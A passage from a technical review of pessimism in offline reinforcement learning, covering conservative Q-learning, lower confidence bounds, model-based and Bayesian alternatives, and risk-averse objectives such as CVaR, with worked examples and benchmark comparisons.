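In the two-action example, the simpler objective lowers the estimated value of the common action by 0.56 and that of the rare one by 5. It lowers the policy's average by 2.78, exactly α more than the full objective does. Theorem 3.2 guarantees that, under the full objective, the estimate of the policy's average value in each recorded state is not too high, but the guarantee does not cover individual actions. This weaker guarantee is enough for predicting how well a policy will do, but the actor also uses the critic to compare individual actions, and those estimates can be wrong in either direction.

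With limited data, the guarantee in Theorem 3.2 also becomes harder to meet as the policy approaches the behaviour policy. The penalty on the average shrinks towards zero while the sampling error remains, so α must be larger to outweigh that error. If the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero and no α is large enough.

Theorem 3.4 concerns the difference in value between actions, so it bears most directly on what the agent does. Kumar and colleagues call CQL "gap-expanding" because, with a large enough α, the average value of the recorded actions exceeds that of the penalised actions by more than it would without the penalty. In the two-action example, a single update widens this gap by 1.78. If the critic overrates an unusual action by less than the added gap, the error no longer determines which action the policy chooses.

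They checked this on recordings of an expert controlling the simulated hopper. For each state, they compared the highest estimate among randomly drawn actions with the estimate for the recorded action. Under CQL, the random actions generally rated lower. BEAR, which Kumar, Tucker and colleagues had published in 2019, was designed to keep the policy within the support of the data, but it left the critic's errors in place. Under BEAR, the random actions rated higher, the difference grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse.

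Theorem 3.5 describes which policy the whole procedure favours. It is the policy that maximises

return according to the data − α / (1 − γ) × average of Σ (π(*a*) − β(*a*))² / β(*a*)

where π is the learned policy, and "return according to the data" means the return in a model of the world built only from the recorded transitions. In this idealised setting, lowering the critic's values amounts to charging the policy for departing from the behaviour policy.

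The penalty can be large. Suppose a one-step problem has the same two actions, α is 1, and the rare action really is better by 5. The policy that maximises the expression above takes the rare action only 32.5% of the time. It would take that action every time only if the advantage were at least 20.

These percentages are the same whether the dataset holds a hundred records or a hundred million, because the penalty depends on proportions, not counts. A count-based penalty would shrink automatically as data accumulate. CQL's penalty doesn't, although the theory permits an engineer to lower α. For a fixed α, CQL penalises actions for being unusual in the data, which is only a rough substitute for epistemic uncertainty. For example, ten thousand records of an action leave little doubt about its immediate reward, even if the dataset contains a million records of another action.

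### Actions that nobody recorded

All of this assumes that the behaviour policy takes every penalised action at least occasionally. Theorem 3.1 requires this explicitly, and Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity that every action has a positive probability in every recorded state. The assumption is needed because the formula for the shift divides by β(*a*), which is zero for actions with no records, such as action C in the earlier example.

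If the values were stored in a table, no Bellman error would counteract the penalty on C's value. The penalty would lower that value at every step while the policy gave C any probability, with no set level at which it would settle. The agent would avoid C whether C was worth −100 or +100.

A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the values of different actions, so lowering C's value also changes the estimates for actions that the network treats as similar. Training on the records of those actions counteracts the change. C's final value depends on how the network generalises, on α and on the length of training. If C is similar enough to a well-recorded action, its value may hardly fall.

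When actions are continuous, nearly every action that CQL penalises is, strictly, one without data. A robot arm's policy, for example, almost never proposes exactly the same torques as a record. Kumar and colleagues extended the lower bound to linear functions and to neural networks under a simplifying theory in which each update changes the network almost linearly. They left a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work. The guarantees are a reason to expect the penalty to help, but the evidence that it does help for the actions that matter most offline comes from experiments.

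### Safe policy improvement

Theorem 3.6 concerns "safe policy improvement", a term from earlier work on learning from limited data. A new policy is a safe improvement if, with high probability, its average return in the real environment is at least the behaviour policy's average return minus a margin ζ.

The margin ζ is a sampling-error term minus the new policy's gain according to the data. The sampling-error term shrinks with the square root of the number of records for each state, but it grows with γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. For long tasks with few records, ζ may be too large to be useful. With plenty of data and a suitable α, ζ can be negative, and then the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

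A policy can score at least as well as the behaviour policy and still cause more harm. Suppose recorded drivers earn 100 points a day for deliveries, lose 500 for a crash and crash on 1% of days, for an average of 95. A learned policy that earns 120 a day and crashes on 2% of days averages 110, so it qualifies as a safe improvement even though it crashes twice as often. If the reward left out crashes, the comparison would ignore them. If the recorded drivers were reckless, an equally reckless policy would meet the standard.

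The guarantee is still useful when the behaviour policy is good. A hospital might reasonably want to know that a treatment policy will do no worse on average than its physicians. But any caution in the new policy then comes from the physicians' records and the reward. A safety critic can address harm more directly by applying the same penalty with its sign reversed, so that it overestimates the harm of unfamiliar actions.

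### The results of 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL mainly on D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots. They compared CQL with imitation of the data, unmodified soft actor-critic, BEAR, and two versions of another method that keeps the policy close to the data. On the scale they used, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

CQL's largest gains came on datasets that mixed good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert records from the two-legged walker, it scored 91.1 and the next-best method scored 2.7. On data from a single mediocre policy, it scored about the same as the best earlier methods. On the walker's expert data, plain imitation scored 125.7 and CQL 121.6, so estimating values brought no improvement there.

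In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot must combine pieces of recorded routes to reach a goal. CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the two medium mazes, where no earlier method got above 8, and about 15 on the two large ones, where all the others scored 0. Given 1% of the records from one agent's training, a version for Atari games scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, against 384 for the better of two existing methods. With 10% of the records, it beat both on three of five games and came second on Seaquest and Asterix.

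The results for the simulated hand are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes CQL as the only method to improve on imitation in these tasks, but on one of the pen datasets imitation scored 56.9 and both versions of CQL scored about 40. On the ball-moving task, every method scored close to 0.

The same paper also reports the error in the critics' predictions. The table gives the predicted value of the learned policy minus the return it achieved, for three hopper datasets.

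| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the upward push | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

CQL underestimated the return on all three datasets, and by much less than the simpler objective did, as the theorems predict. Taking the lowest of 20 critics' estimates still left enormous overestimates, which is consistent with SAC-N later needing hundreds of critics on the hopper tasks. The table covers only the hopper and doesn't measure whether it fell over less often, but it is direct evidence that CQL corrects the critic's errors where taking the minimum over 20 critics fails.

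### Too much pessimism

CQL's score depends heavily on α. If α is too small, the policy exploits the critic's errors, and if it is too large, the policy stays close to the behaviour policy even when the data contain better behaviour. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) cites three earlier papers that found CQL extremely sensitive to α, and reports the same sensitivity in its own tests on the walker. This is a problem because the obvious way to choose α is to try several values in the real environment, which an offline method is not supposed to need.

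Mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ), which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives unfamiliar actions a specific target value instead of lowering their estimates without a set limit. The algorithm trains a generative model to imitate the behaviour policy, draws several plausible actions from it in each state, and finds the highest value among them. It then trains the critic to give out-of-distribution actions about that value. In the three-action example, the best recorded action has an estimate of 7, so MCQ would lower C from 9 to about 7, whereas ordinary CQL might lower it much further. Under MCQ, C then has no clear advantage over the recorded actions, but it doesn't look much worse than them either.

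The milder treatment does better than CQL on some tasks and worse on others. In the comparison by Kim and Oh, MCQ averages 79.2 over 15 datasets from walking and running robots, and CQL averages 67.3. In the mazes, MCQ averages 46.4 and CQL 50.6, and on the two large mazes MCQ scores only 2.5 and 7.5. MCQ also relies on its model of the behaviour policy, and if the model generates an action that nobody took, the target itself may come from a critic error. A mild penalty on unseen actions also doesn't correct the estimate of 7 for action B, which came from four lucky records.

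Nakamoto and colleagues introduced Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning) in 2023 to address a problem that appears when an agent trained offline continues learning online. Suppose the behaviour policy earns a return of 50 from some state and the learned policy earns 60, but CQL has pushed the learned policy's estimated value down to 20. Once online, the agent tries a poor action and earns 30. This looks better than 20, so the policy moves towards the poor action and its performance drops until the estimates recover.

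Cal-QL stops the penalty from pushing value estimates below the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy, whose returns the algorithm can compute from the records. In the example, the penalty would no longer act on an estimate below 50, and an action that earns 30 would look as bad as it is. The estimates can still be below the learned policy's true value of 60.

Kim and Oh trained agents with several methods for 250,000 steps offline and then 300,000 online. An agent that switched from CQL to soft actor-critic lost performance at the start of the online phase, and it lost more with a larger α. Cal-QL avoided this drop but then improved much more slowly than Kim and Oh's own method.

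### Conservative Peng's Q(λ)

That method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty and changes the Bellman target. After the first reward, CPQL relies partly on what happened next in the recording, and not only on the critic's estimate. Its target for an action is

*r* + γ × [ (1 − λ) × critic's estimate for the policy's next action + λ × target for the next recorded step ]

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm takes a stretch of five recorded steps and computes the targets backwards from the last one. At λ = 0 the method reduces to a one-step target, as in CQL. Jing Peng and Ronald Williams proposed this kind of target for online learning in 1994.

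In the warehouse example, the critic valued unloading at 10 when its true value was 4, so the one-step target for turning left was 11 instead of 5.6. If the rest of the recording gives a target of 4 for the action taken at the loading bay and λ is 0.5, the new target is 2 + 0.9 × (5 + 2) = 8.3. This halves the error, because half of the estimate now comes from the recording.

The recorded actions come from the behaviour policy rather than the learned policy, which biases the estimates. Without the penalty, and with enough updates, the estimates approach the values of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. Online learning researchers regard this bias as a drawback, but Kim and Oh argue that it helps offline because it keeps the estimates close to values the data support, so a smaller α is enough.

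In the two-action example with λ at 0.5, the mixture takes the common action 70% of the time and the rare one 30%. The penalty still shifts the two values by +0.44 and −4, but the mixture's average value falls by 0.89, half of the 1.78 under CQL.

Kim and Oh prove that, apart from sampling error, the mixture earns at least as much as the behaviour policy. They overstate the novelty of this result when they say that earlier conservative methods had not achieved it, because with λ set to 0 their inequality is the one that Theorem 3.6 already gives for CQL without sampling error. Their bound on the distance from the best possible policy adds more, suggesting that a large λ helps when the behaviour policy is close to optimal and that λ needs more careful tuning when it isn't. They also acknowledge that performance may suffer on low-quality data, where one-step targets can be preferable. In their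 tests on the walker, CPQL's score varied less with α than CQL's did, but CPQL depends more on how good the recorded behaviour was.

### How the method ranks now

In the same comparison, CQL scores well below newer methods. The comparison also includes TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3's actor; implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates the critic on actions absent from the data; and EPQ, a successor to CQL that concentrates the penalty on states where the data cover too few actions. The table gives average scores calculated from the totals Kim and Oh report.

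| Method | Walking and running (15 datasets) | Simulated hand (8) | Mazes (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| MCQ | 79.2 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| EPQ | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

CQL now beats only imitation on the walking and running tasks, and it doesn't beat even imitation on the hand tasks. It does better in the mazes, and in one of the smallest it still scores 84.0 to CPQL's 68.6.

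This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method, so its exact ranking should be treated with some caution. The paper reports new CQL runs on the walking and running datasets, but its CQL figures for the hand and maze tasks are identical to those from 2020. The new results also differ a good deal from the original ones. CQL's score on the hopper's medium data fell from 86.6 to 53.0, while its score on one of the walker's datasets rose from 32.6 to 81.8. Revisions to the D4RL datasets may explain part of this. CQL trails the best of its successors on the walking tasks by about 16 points, which is probably too much for such details to explain entirely.

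Researchers still use CQL as a point of comparison and as a component of other methods. CPQL uses its log-sum-exp penalty unchanged. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a leading example of methods that regulate values rather than restrict the policy, although Theorem 3.5 shows that the two approaches can be equivalent. Their own method changes which actions enter the Bellman targets, without adjusting the critics' values. It shifts each next action slightly from the policy's choice in the direction that raises the two critics' lower confidence bound, so the targets rely less on actions the critics disagree about. They add this to TD3+BC and to a diffusion-based method, and report that it improves both.

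## Lower confidence bounds: what pessimism guarantees and what it costs

With a lower confidence bound, the agent subtracts a penalty from each value estimate and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty depends on the number of records and shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the penalty in conservative Q-learning doesn't shrink for a given α. Choosing actions this way comes with a guarantee about how good the resulting policy will be. Critics argue that an agent should consider everything an untried action might turn out to be, not only the worst.

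### A penalty that shrinks as data accumulate

The average of *n* independent rewards typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, so a natural penalty is a constant divided by √*n*. With a constant of 6, the three actions from the earlier example compare as follows.

| Action | Records | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 5 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 5 |
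| B | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | unlimited | ruled out | −100 |

The agent picks A, the best of the three. The constant depends on how confident the agent should be in the bound. If B's individual rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the penalty equals two standard errors, and the true value falls below the bound about 2% of the time.

Halving the penalty takes four times as many records. If B had seven records and still averaged 7, its bound would be 4.73 and the agent would switch to it, so a long enough lucky streak can mislead a pessimistic agent too.

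The formula divides by zero for C, and treating the result as an unlimited penalty rules C out. The algorithm in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) instead gives an untried action the same penalty as an action with one record. That penalty would be 6 here, so C would score 3 and the agent would still pick A. But C's estimate of 9 was arbitrary. If the network had produced 11, C would have scored 5 and the agent would have taken it. A finite penalty is sure to protect the agent only if it is at least as large as the error, which for C is 109.

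### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this rule to tasks with *H* steps. They assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and don't discount later rewards. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step *h*, it computes

Q_*h*(*s*, *a*) = estimated average of [ *r* + V_*h*+1(*s′*) ] − Γ_*h*(*s*, *a*)

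V_*h*(*s*) = highest Q_*h*(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*

Here V_*h*+1(*s′*) is the value the algorithm has already computed for the next state, and Γ is the penalty. The algorithm limits each estimate to between 0 and the number of steps left, because no true value can lie outside that range. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q-value at each step. Jin and colleagues subtract the penalty, whereas online algorithms often add a similar term as a bonus so that the agent tries unfamiliar actions.

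Because each value includes the penalties of later steps, penalties add up along a path. If the penalty is 6/√*n* for a step with *n* records, ten steps with 400 records each have a total penalty of 3, the same as a single step with four records.

When numerical features describe the states and actions, the penalty depends on how well the data cover an action's features. An action with no records can have a small penalty if the records of other actions allow an accurate estimate of its value. This works when rewards and transitions are linear in those features. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying such bounds to arbitrary deep-network features can produce misleading confidence.

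### Why one good policy is enough

The guarantee requires every penalty to be at least as large as the error in the estimate it applies to, for all states, actions and steps at once. If this holds with high probability, then with the same probability

best possible return − learned policy's return ≤ 2 × total penalty along the best policy's path

where the total is an average over the paths that the best policy might take.

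The proof is short for a task with one step. Let *q*(*a*) be an action's true value, *q̂*(*a*) its estimate and *â* the action the agent chooses. Then for any other action *a*,

*q*(*â*) ≥ *q̂*(*â*) − Γ(*â*) ≥ *q̂*(*a*) − Γ(*a*) ≥ *q*(*a*) − 2Γ(*a*)

The first inequality holds because the penalty is at least as large as the error in the chosen action's estimate. The second holds because the agent chose the action with the highest lower bound. The third holds because the estimate for *a* is at most Γ(*a*) too low. If *a* is action A, whose penalty is 0.3, the chosen action is worth at least 5 − 0.6 = 4.4.

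The result does not include the chosen action's own penalty, Γ(*â*). Without pessimism, the same reasoning shows only that *q*(*â*) ≥ *q*(*a*) − Γ(*a*) − Γ(*â*). The last term can be very large, because an agent that maximises raw estimates tends to choose actions with large errors.

For longer tasks, the argument repeats at each step. Jin and colleagues state the theorem for the best policy, but the same argument works for any policy. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose path the data cover well, even if the data are thin elsewhere.

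Suppose one action is worth 1 and has 10,000 records, while 99 others are worth 0 and have one record each. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the 99 worthless actions averages about 2.5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will almost certainly pick a worthless one. Now suppose the agent first subtracts a penalty of 3/√*n* from each estimate, where *n* is the action's number of records. The good action scores about 0.97, and a worthless one can beat it only if its single reward exceeds 3.97. This happens for at least one of the 99 in about 0.4% of datasets, so the agent can usually avoid them without more data.

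The penalties must hold for all actions at once, because a bound that is reliable for an action chosen in advance can fail for one chosen because it scored well.

### Measuring coverage

A concentrability coefficient measures how well a dataset covers a policy. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of the share of time the policy spends on a pair to that pair's share of the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 20. When the penalty is proportional to 1/√*n*, a policy with a coefficient of 20 needs about 20 times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1 to get the same guarantee.

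Pessimism needs a finite coefficient for only one good policy, whereas much of the earlier theory required the data to cover every state and action, or every policy the learner might consider. No single trajectory in the dataset has to follow the good policy from start to finish. If some drivers recorded the first half of a good route and others recorded the second half, the data cover the whole route.

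If the good policy ever uses a pair that the data can't contain, the coefficient is infinite. Steier notes that no method can then reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

The algorithm doesn't need to know which policy the data cover, but engineers can't calculate the guaranteed limit on the loss without knowing the best policy. They can calculate the learned policy's pessimistic value, and if the penalties are valid, the policy's true return should be at least that high. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deploying a policy, and not deploying it if coverage is poor.

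Jin and colleagues also prove that, in problems with linear structure, for every algorithm there is some environment and dataset where it loses at least a fixed fraction of a similar sum along the best policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration matches this limit apart from a multiplier, so it is close to the best possible in the worst case.

That multiplier can be very large. In a task with 20 state-action pairs and ten steps, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point out of a possible 10 would take more than 400 million records of every step on the best path, if the unspecified constant in the paper's basic penalty is set to 1. Practical algorithms use much smaller penalties, so the theorem explains why pessimism can work but rarely guarantees how well a particular robot will perform.

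### Learned models and the worst case

Some offline methods train a model of the environment on the data, then train the policy partly on experience simulated by that model. The policy can exploit a model's errors just as it can exploit a critic's, and three well-known methods counter this with pessimism.

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward based on the model's uncertainty. One way to measure this uncertainty is to train several models and see how much their predictions differ. If three models predict rewards of 20, 9 and −2 for action C, the average is 9 and the standard deviation is about 9, so a penalty of one standard deviation lowers C's reward to about 0. MOReL, from Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, ends the simulation with a large negative reward when the models' predictions differ too much. COMBO, from 2021, applies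 the penalty from conservative Q-learning to simulated states and actions, without estimating uncertainty.

All of these can be read as planning against the worst model that fits the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the objective as

choose the policy that maximises: the lowest return over all plausible models

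In the three-action example, the data are consistent with any value from 4.7 to 5.3 for A and from 4 to 10 for B, and do not constrain C's value. Under the worst model for each action, A is worth 4.7, B is worth 4, and C is worth the lowest value the agent considers possible. Choosing the action with the best worst case is therefore the same as choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound. MOPO's penalty is a softer version, since it lowers the value of uncertain actions without assuming the worst case.

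### Averaging over plausible models

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, propose a different objective:

choose the policy that maximises: the average return over all plausible models

The average gives more weight to models that are more probable given the data and the agent's prior beliefs. Ghosh and colleagues show that maximising this average generally requires a policy with memory. The agent acts as if it were in one of many possible environments without knowing which, so everything it observes is evidence about which one it is in. They prove that in some problems the best policy without memory does far worse than the best policy with it.

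One of their examples is a driver whose data mostly cover main roads, with a few trips along a shorter side street. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes and the side street takes 20 if it is clear. If it is blocked, the driver finds out after 3 minutes, turns back and takes the main road, for a total of 36. If the street is clear half the time, an adaptive driver who tries it first takes 28 minutes on average. A pessimist stays on the main road and always takes 30, which is 6 minutes faster than the adaptive driver when the side street is blocked.

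In their other main example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the agent sometimes misreads it. If the agent picks a locked door, a policy without memory will keep trying that door forever because the current state hasn't changed, while a policy with memory will try another.

The comparison between pessimistic and Bayesian methods therefore mixes two questions: whether to plan for the worst case or the average, and whether the policy can learn from what happens after deployment. In the room with four doors, memory helps even when planning only for the worst case. Any door might be the unlocked one, so a policy that commits to a single door can fail, while one that remembers which doors it has tried can try each in turn and always succeed.

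Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called APE-V, which trains an ensemble of critics and a policy that also takes a weight for each critic as input. The weights are equal at the start of each episode. After each step, the algorithm calculates each critic's error, which is the difference between its estimate and the reward received plus its estimate for the next state, and multiplies the critic's weight by exp(−error²). If two critics start with equal weights and have errors of 0.5 and 2, the first ends up with 98% of their combined weight. The policy chooses actions that score well on the weighted average of the critics' estimates.

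In the locked-door task, APE-V often succeeded even when only one critic had identified the correct door from the picture. A pessimistic policy did poorly in those cases because disagreement among the critics lowered the estimated value of the correct door. In mazes unlike those in training, APE-V found the exit 79% of the time after training on 1,000 mazes, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version. After training on 200 mazes, the rates were 31% and 23%.

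On the standard robot datasets, APE-V scored slightly higher than SAC-N on most of the reported tasks and slightly lower on one hopper dataset. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement relatively minor and suggest that these datasets rarely leave the agent several distinct possibilities to choose between.

### An arm that nobody pulled

Ni and colleagues illustrate the downside of pessimism with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each pull pays 1 or nothing. The first arm pays half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. After training, the agent gets 100 pulls.

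An ensemble of reward models trained on these data gave similar predictions for the first arm, but the predictions for the second varied about ten times as much. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement among the models always pulls the first arm, whatever the second is worth. The Bayesian agent, which has no penalty, tries the second arm for a while and then settles on whichever seems better.

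Suppose the Bayesian agent needs ten pulls to find out whether the second arm is better. If that arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent collects about 90 rewards and the pessimist 50. If it gives a reward 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent collects about 46 and the pessimist still collects 50. Trying the arm risks losing about 4 rewards for a chance to gain about 40. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment, with a small loss when the second arm was worse and a clear gain when it was better.

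The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration is consistent with this result. The data cover the policy that always pulls the first arm, and the pessimist matches that policy exactly. If the second arm is better, the data don't cover the best policy, so the guarantee allows a large loss.

### Long simulations instead of penalties

Removing the penalty brings back the problem that led engineers to adopt it, because the policy can again exploit overestimated values. The algorithm that Ni and colleagues built, NEUBAY, limits this mainly by running long simulations. After *k* simulated steps, the target for an action is

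discounted sum of *k* simulated rewards + γ^*k* × critic's estimate at the end

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 100 in the critic's estimate contributes 95 to the target after 5 steps, but only about 8 after 256. At 256 steps, the target depends mostly on the model's predicted rewards.

Model errors also grow over a long simulation, so NEUBAY ends the simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It still uses the critic's estimate at that point, whereas MOReL would impose a large negative reward. Disagreement therefore limits the length of the simulation without penalising uncertain actions. NEUBAY also uses 100 models and layer normalisation, which keeps their predictions from growing without limit.

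The algorithm needed long simulations. With them, its average score on twelve datasets from walking and running robots was 80.1. When it stopped simulations at the 90th percentile of disagreement over the recorded state-action pairs, they were much shorter and the score fell to 22.5. The critics' estimates rose far above the returns that the policies achieved.

Nauman and colleagues found that online agents can control overestimation without pessimistic critics, and NEUBAY suggests that some offline agents can too. But Ni and colleagues' definition of "explicit conservatism" excludes general remedies for overestimation borrowed from online learning, so an algorithm could take the lower of two critics' estimates and still count as free of explicit conservatism.

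### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with earlier methods on 33 datasets. The table gives average scores, with the best competing model-based method for each group. The NeoRL benchmark has less varied recorded behaviour than D4RL.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
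| Simulated hand (D4RL) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes (D4RL) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

They describe NEUBAY as competitive with the leading pessimistic methods, which is fair for the first group but overstates its results on the mazes. NEUBAY set new records on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

The results depend strongly on the type of data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor recorded behaviour, 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderately broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. Pessimism tends to do better when the data contain a fairly good policy and little else, which fits the theory that it needs only one good policy in the data. Copying the recorded behaviour is less useful when that behaviour is poor.

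A fairer test of the penalty is to add it to NEUBAY and leave everything else unchanged. When Ni and colleagues did this on the twelve walking and running datasets from D4RL, small penalties made almost no difference, with average scores of 79.8 and 80.4, but the largest lowered the average to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks. On one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while in the mazes every penalty they tried hurt performance. The best penalty size also varied, and they tuned two other settings for each dataset in the real test environment, a common shortcut that offline methods aren't supposed to need.

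Without memory, NEUBAY can't adapt during an episode. That version scored 75.8 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, against 80.1 with memory, and did slightly better than the full algorithm on NeoRL. Memory mattered much more in the mazes NEUBAY could solve, where removing it lowered the average score from 43.2 to 1.3. So on the walking tasks, the experiments give stronger evidence that long simulations can replace penalties than that adapting after deployment helps.

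Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that benchmarks rarely test whether a policy adapts and improves over repeated episodes. In their view, pessimism suits a policy that stays fixed after training but can handicap one that keeps learning. If training leaves a useful action with almost no chance of being selected, later learning may never find it. They acknowledge that some pessimism may still be necessary and that it fits naturally with safety when mistakes have serious consequences. There is little theory so far about which datasets favour adaptive policies.

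### When the unseen arm may be catastrophic

In Ni and colleagues' bandit, the lowest reward on any pull is 0, and the agent has plenty of pulls left to recover. Suppose instead that the unseen arm either gives a reward of 1 every time or causes a single large loss, after which the agent returns to the familiar arm. If the arm is good, trying it gains 50 points over 100 pulls. An agent that maximises its average return should therefore try the arm only if the probability of the bad outcome is below a threshold.

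| Loss if the arm is bad | Try it if the probability is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% |

So a Bayesian agent will avoid the arm if it considers a catastrophe likely enough. But the dataset contains no pulls of this arm, so that probability must come from the agent's prior. In the experiment, the models were trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, and their predictions for the unseen arm reflected how neural networks happen to extrapolate. Such an ensemble is unlikely to include a model that predicts a loss of 10,000.

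A penalty based on the number of records avoids this problem. It can rule out the unseen arm simply because the arm has no records, without any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. This is an argument for pessimism as a form of caution, separate from its use in correcting the critic's errors. The argument is weaker for penalties based on disagreement between models, since models that all wrongly predict a good reward may disagree very little.

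Adapting after deployment is also less useful if the first mistake is irreversible. The driver in Ghosh and colleagues' example sees the traffic in time to turn back, but a driver who goes onto a collapsing bridge can't try another route afterward. Memory helps only if a warning comes before the harm or the agent survives to use what it has learned.

Avoiding the unknown is cautious only if the familiar option is acceptable. If hospital records cover only one treatment and a fifth of patients die under it, a pessimistic policy will keep choosing that treatment over an untried one that might save most of those who die.

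Ni and colleagues recommend restoring penalties for uncertainty where safety is critical. Their experiments are little help in deciding how large those penalties should be, because a simulated robot that falls over only loses points.

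## Ignorance, risk and harm: what a pessimistic value can be about

Researchers use the word "caution" for at least three things. An agent may avoid actions it knows little about, which the methods described so far encourage. It may be risk-averse, avoiding actions that occasionally turn out very badly even when it knows the odds. Or it may keep some specific harm, such as crashes, below a fixed limit while it pursues reward. An agent can have one of these traits without the others, so an agent with a very pessimistic critic may still crash regularly.

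### A familiar action that sometimes goes wrong

Suppose the agent from the three-action example gains a fourth action, D, which gives a reward of 7 in 99% of cases and −93 in the other 1%. Its average reward is 0.99 × 7 − 0.01 × 93 = 6. The dataset contains 400 records of D, the same number as for A. Four of the D records are losses, so the agent estimates the average correctly.

| | Action A | Action D |
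|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5 | 6 |
| Average minus a penalty of 6/√400 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Average in the worst 5% of cases | 5 | −13 |
| Probability of a loss | 0 | 1% |

With a penalty based on the number of records, D still scores one point higher than A. The agent picks D, and if a reward of −93 means a crash, it crashes about once every hundred attempts. More data wouldn't change its choice, because the critic's estimates contain no error to correct.

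An engineer might try to fix this by scaling the penalty to how much an action's rewards vary. D's rewards have a standard deviation of about 10, so the average of 400 records has a standard error of about 0.5. Subtracting two standard errors brings D down to about 5.0, level with A, which pays 5 every time. But with 40,000 records, two standard errors are only 0.1, and D scores 5.9. This penalty reflects the possible error in the estimated average, which shrinks as data accumulate even though D still crashes just as often.

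### Averaging the worst cases

A risk-averse agent would need a different objective. One of the most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst given fraction of cases. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that compares engineering methods with animal behaviour, define it as

CVaR_ζ = average of *G*, given that *G* ≤ *v*_ζ

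where *G* is the return, ζ is the chosen fraction and *v*_ζ is the cutoff below which that fraction of returns falls. The formula needs a small adjustment for D, because most of its outcomes tie at 7. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% that are losses and enough of the 7s to make up the other 4%, so the average is (1 × (−93) + 4 × 7) / 5 = −13. A's is 5, and the agent picks A.

The choice of fraction determines which action scores higher. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and D scores 6 to A's 5. The two actions tie at 50%, and A scores higher at any smaller fraction. At 1% or below, D's CVaR is −93, its worst outcome.

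Another way to express risk aversion is to subtract a multiple of the variance of the returns. Unlike the standard error, this variance doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Mahajan and Seymour point out that it treats good and bad surprises alike. An action that pays 5 in 99% of cases and 105 in the rest has the same average and variance as D, so a variance penalty gives both the same score. CVaR differs between them, because the worst 5% of returns from the action with the rare gain average 5.

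In tasks with several steps, engineers have to decide whether to apply CVaR once to the whole return or at every step. The second version, called nested CVaR, can be far more pessimistic over a long task. If an agent takes D ten times in a row, the worst 5% of total returns average about −39, but nested CVaR gives −130 because it treats each step's outcome as if it fell within the worst 5% for that step.

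CVaR, which researchers also use to model timid behaviour in animals, requires an estimate of how an action's returns are distributed, so it does not help with action C, which has no records. An agent could be extremely risk-averse about known odds and still take C because its network happened to predict good returns.

### Putting a limit on harm

Both approaches so far combine everything into a single score. The alternative is to record harm separately, as a cost *c*, and solve a constrained Markov decision process:

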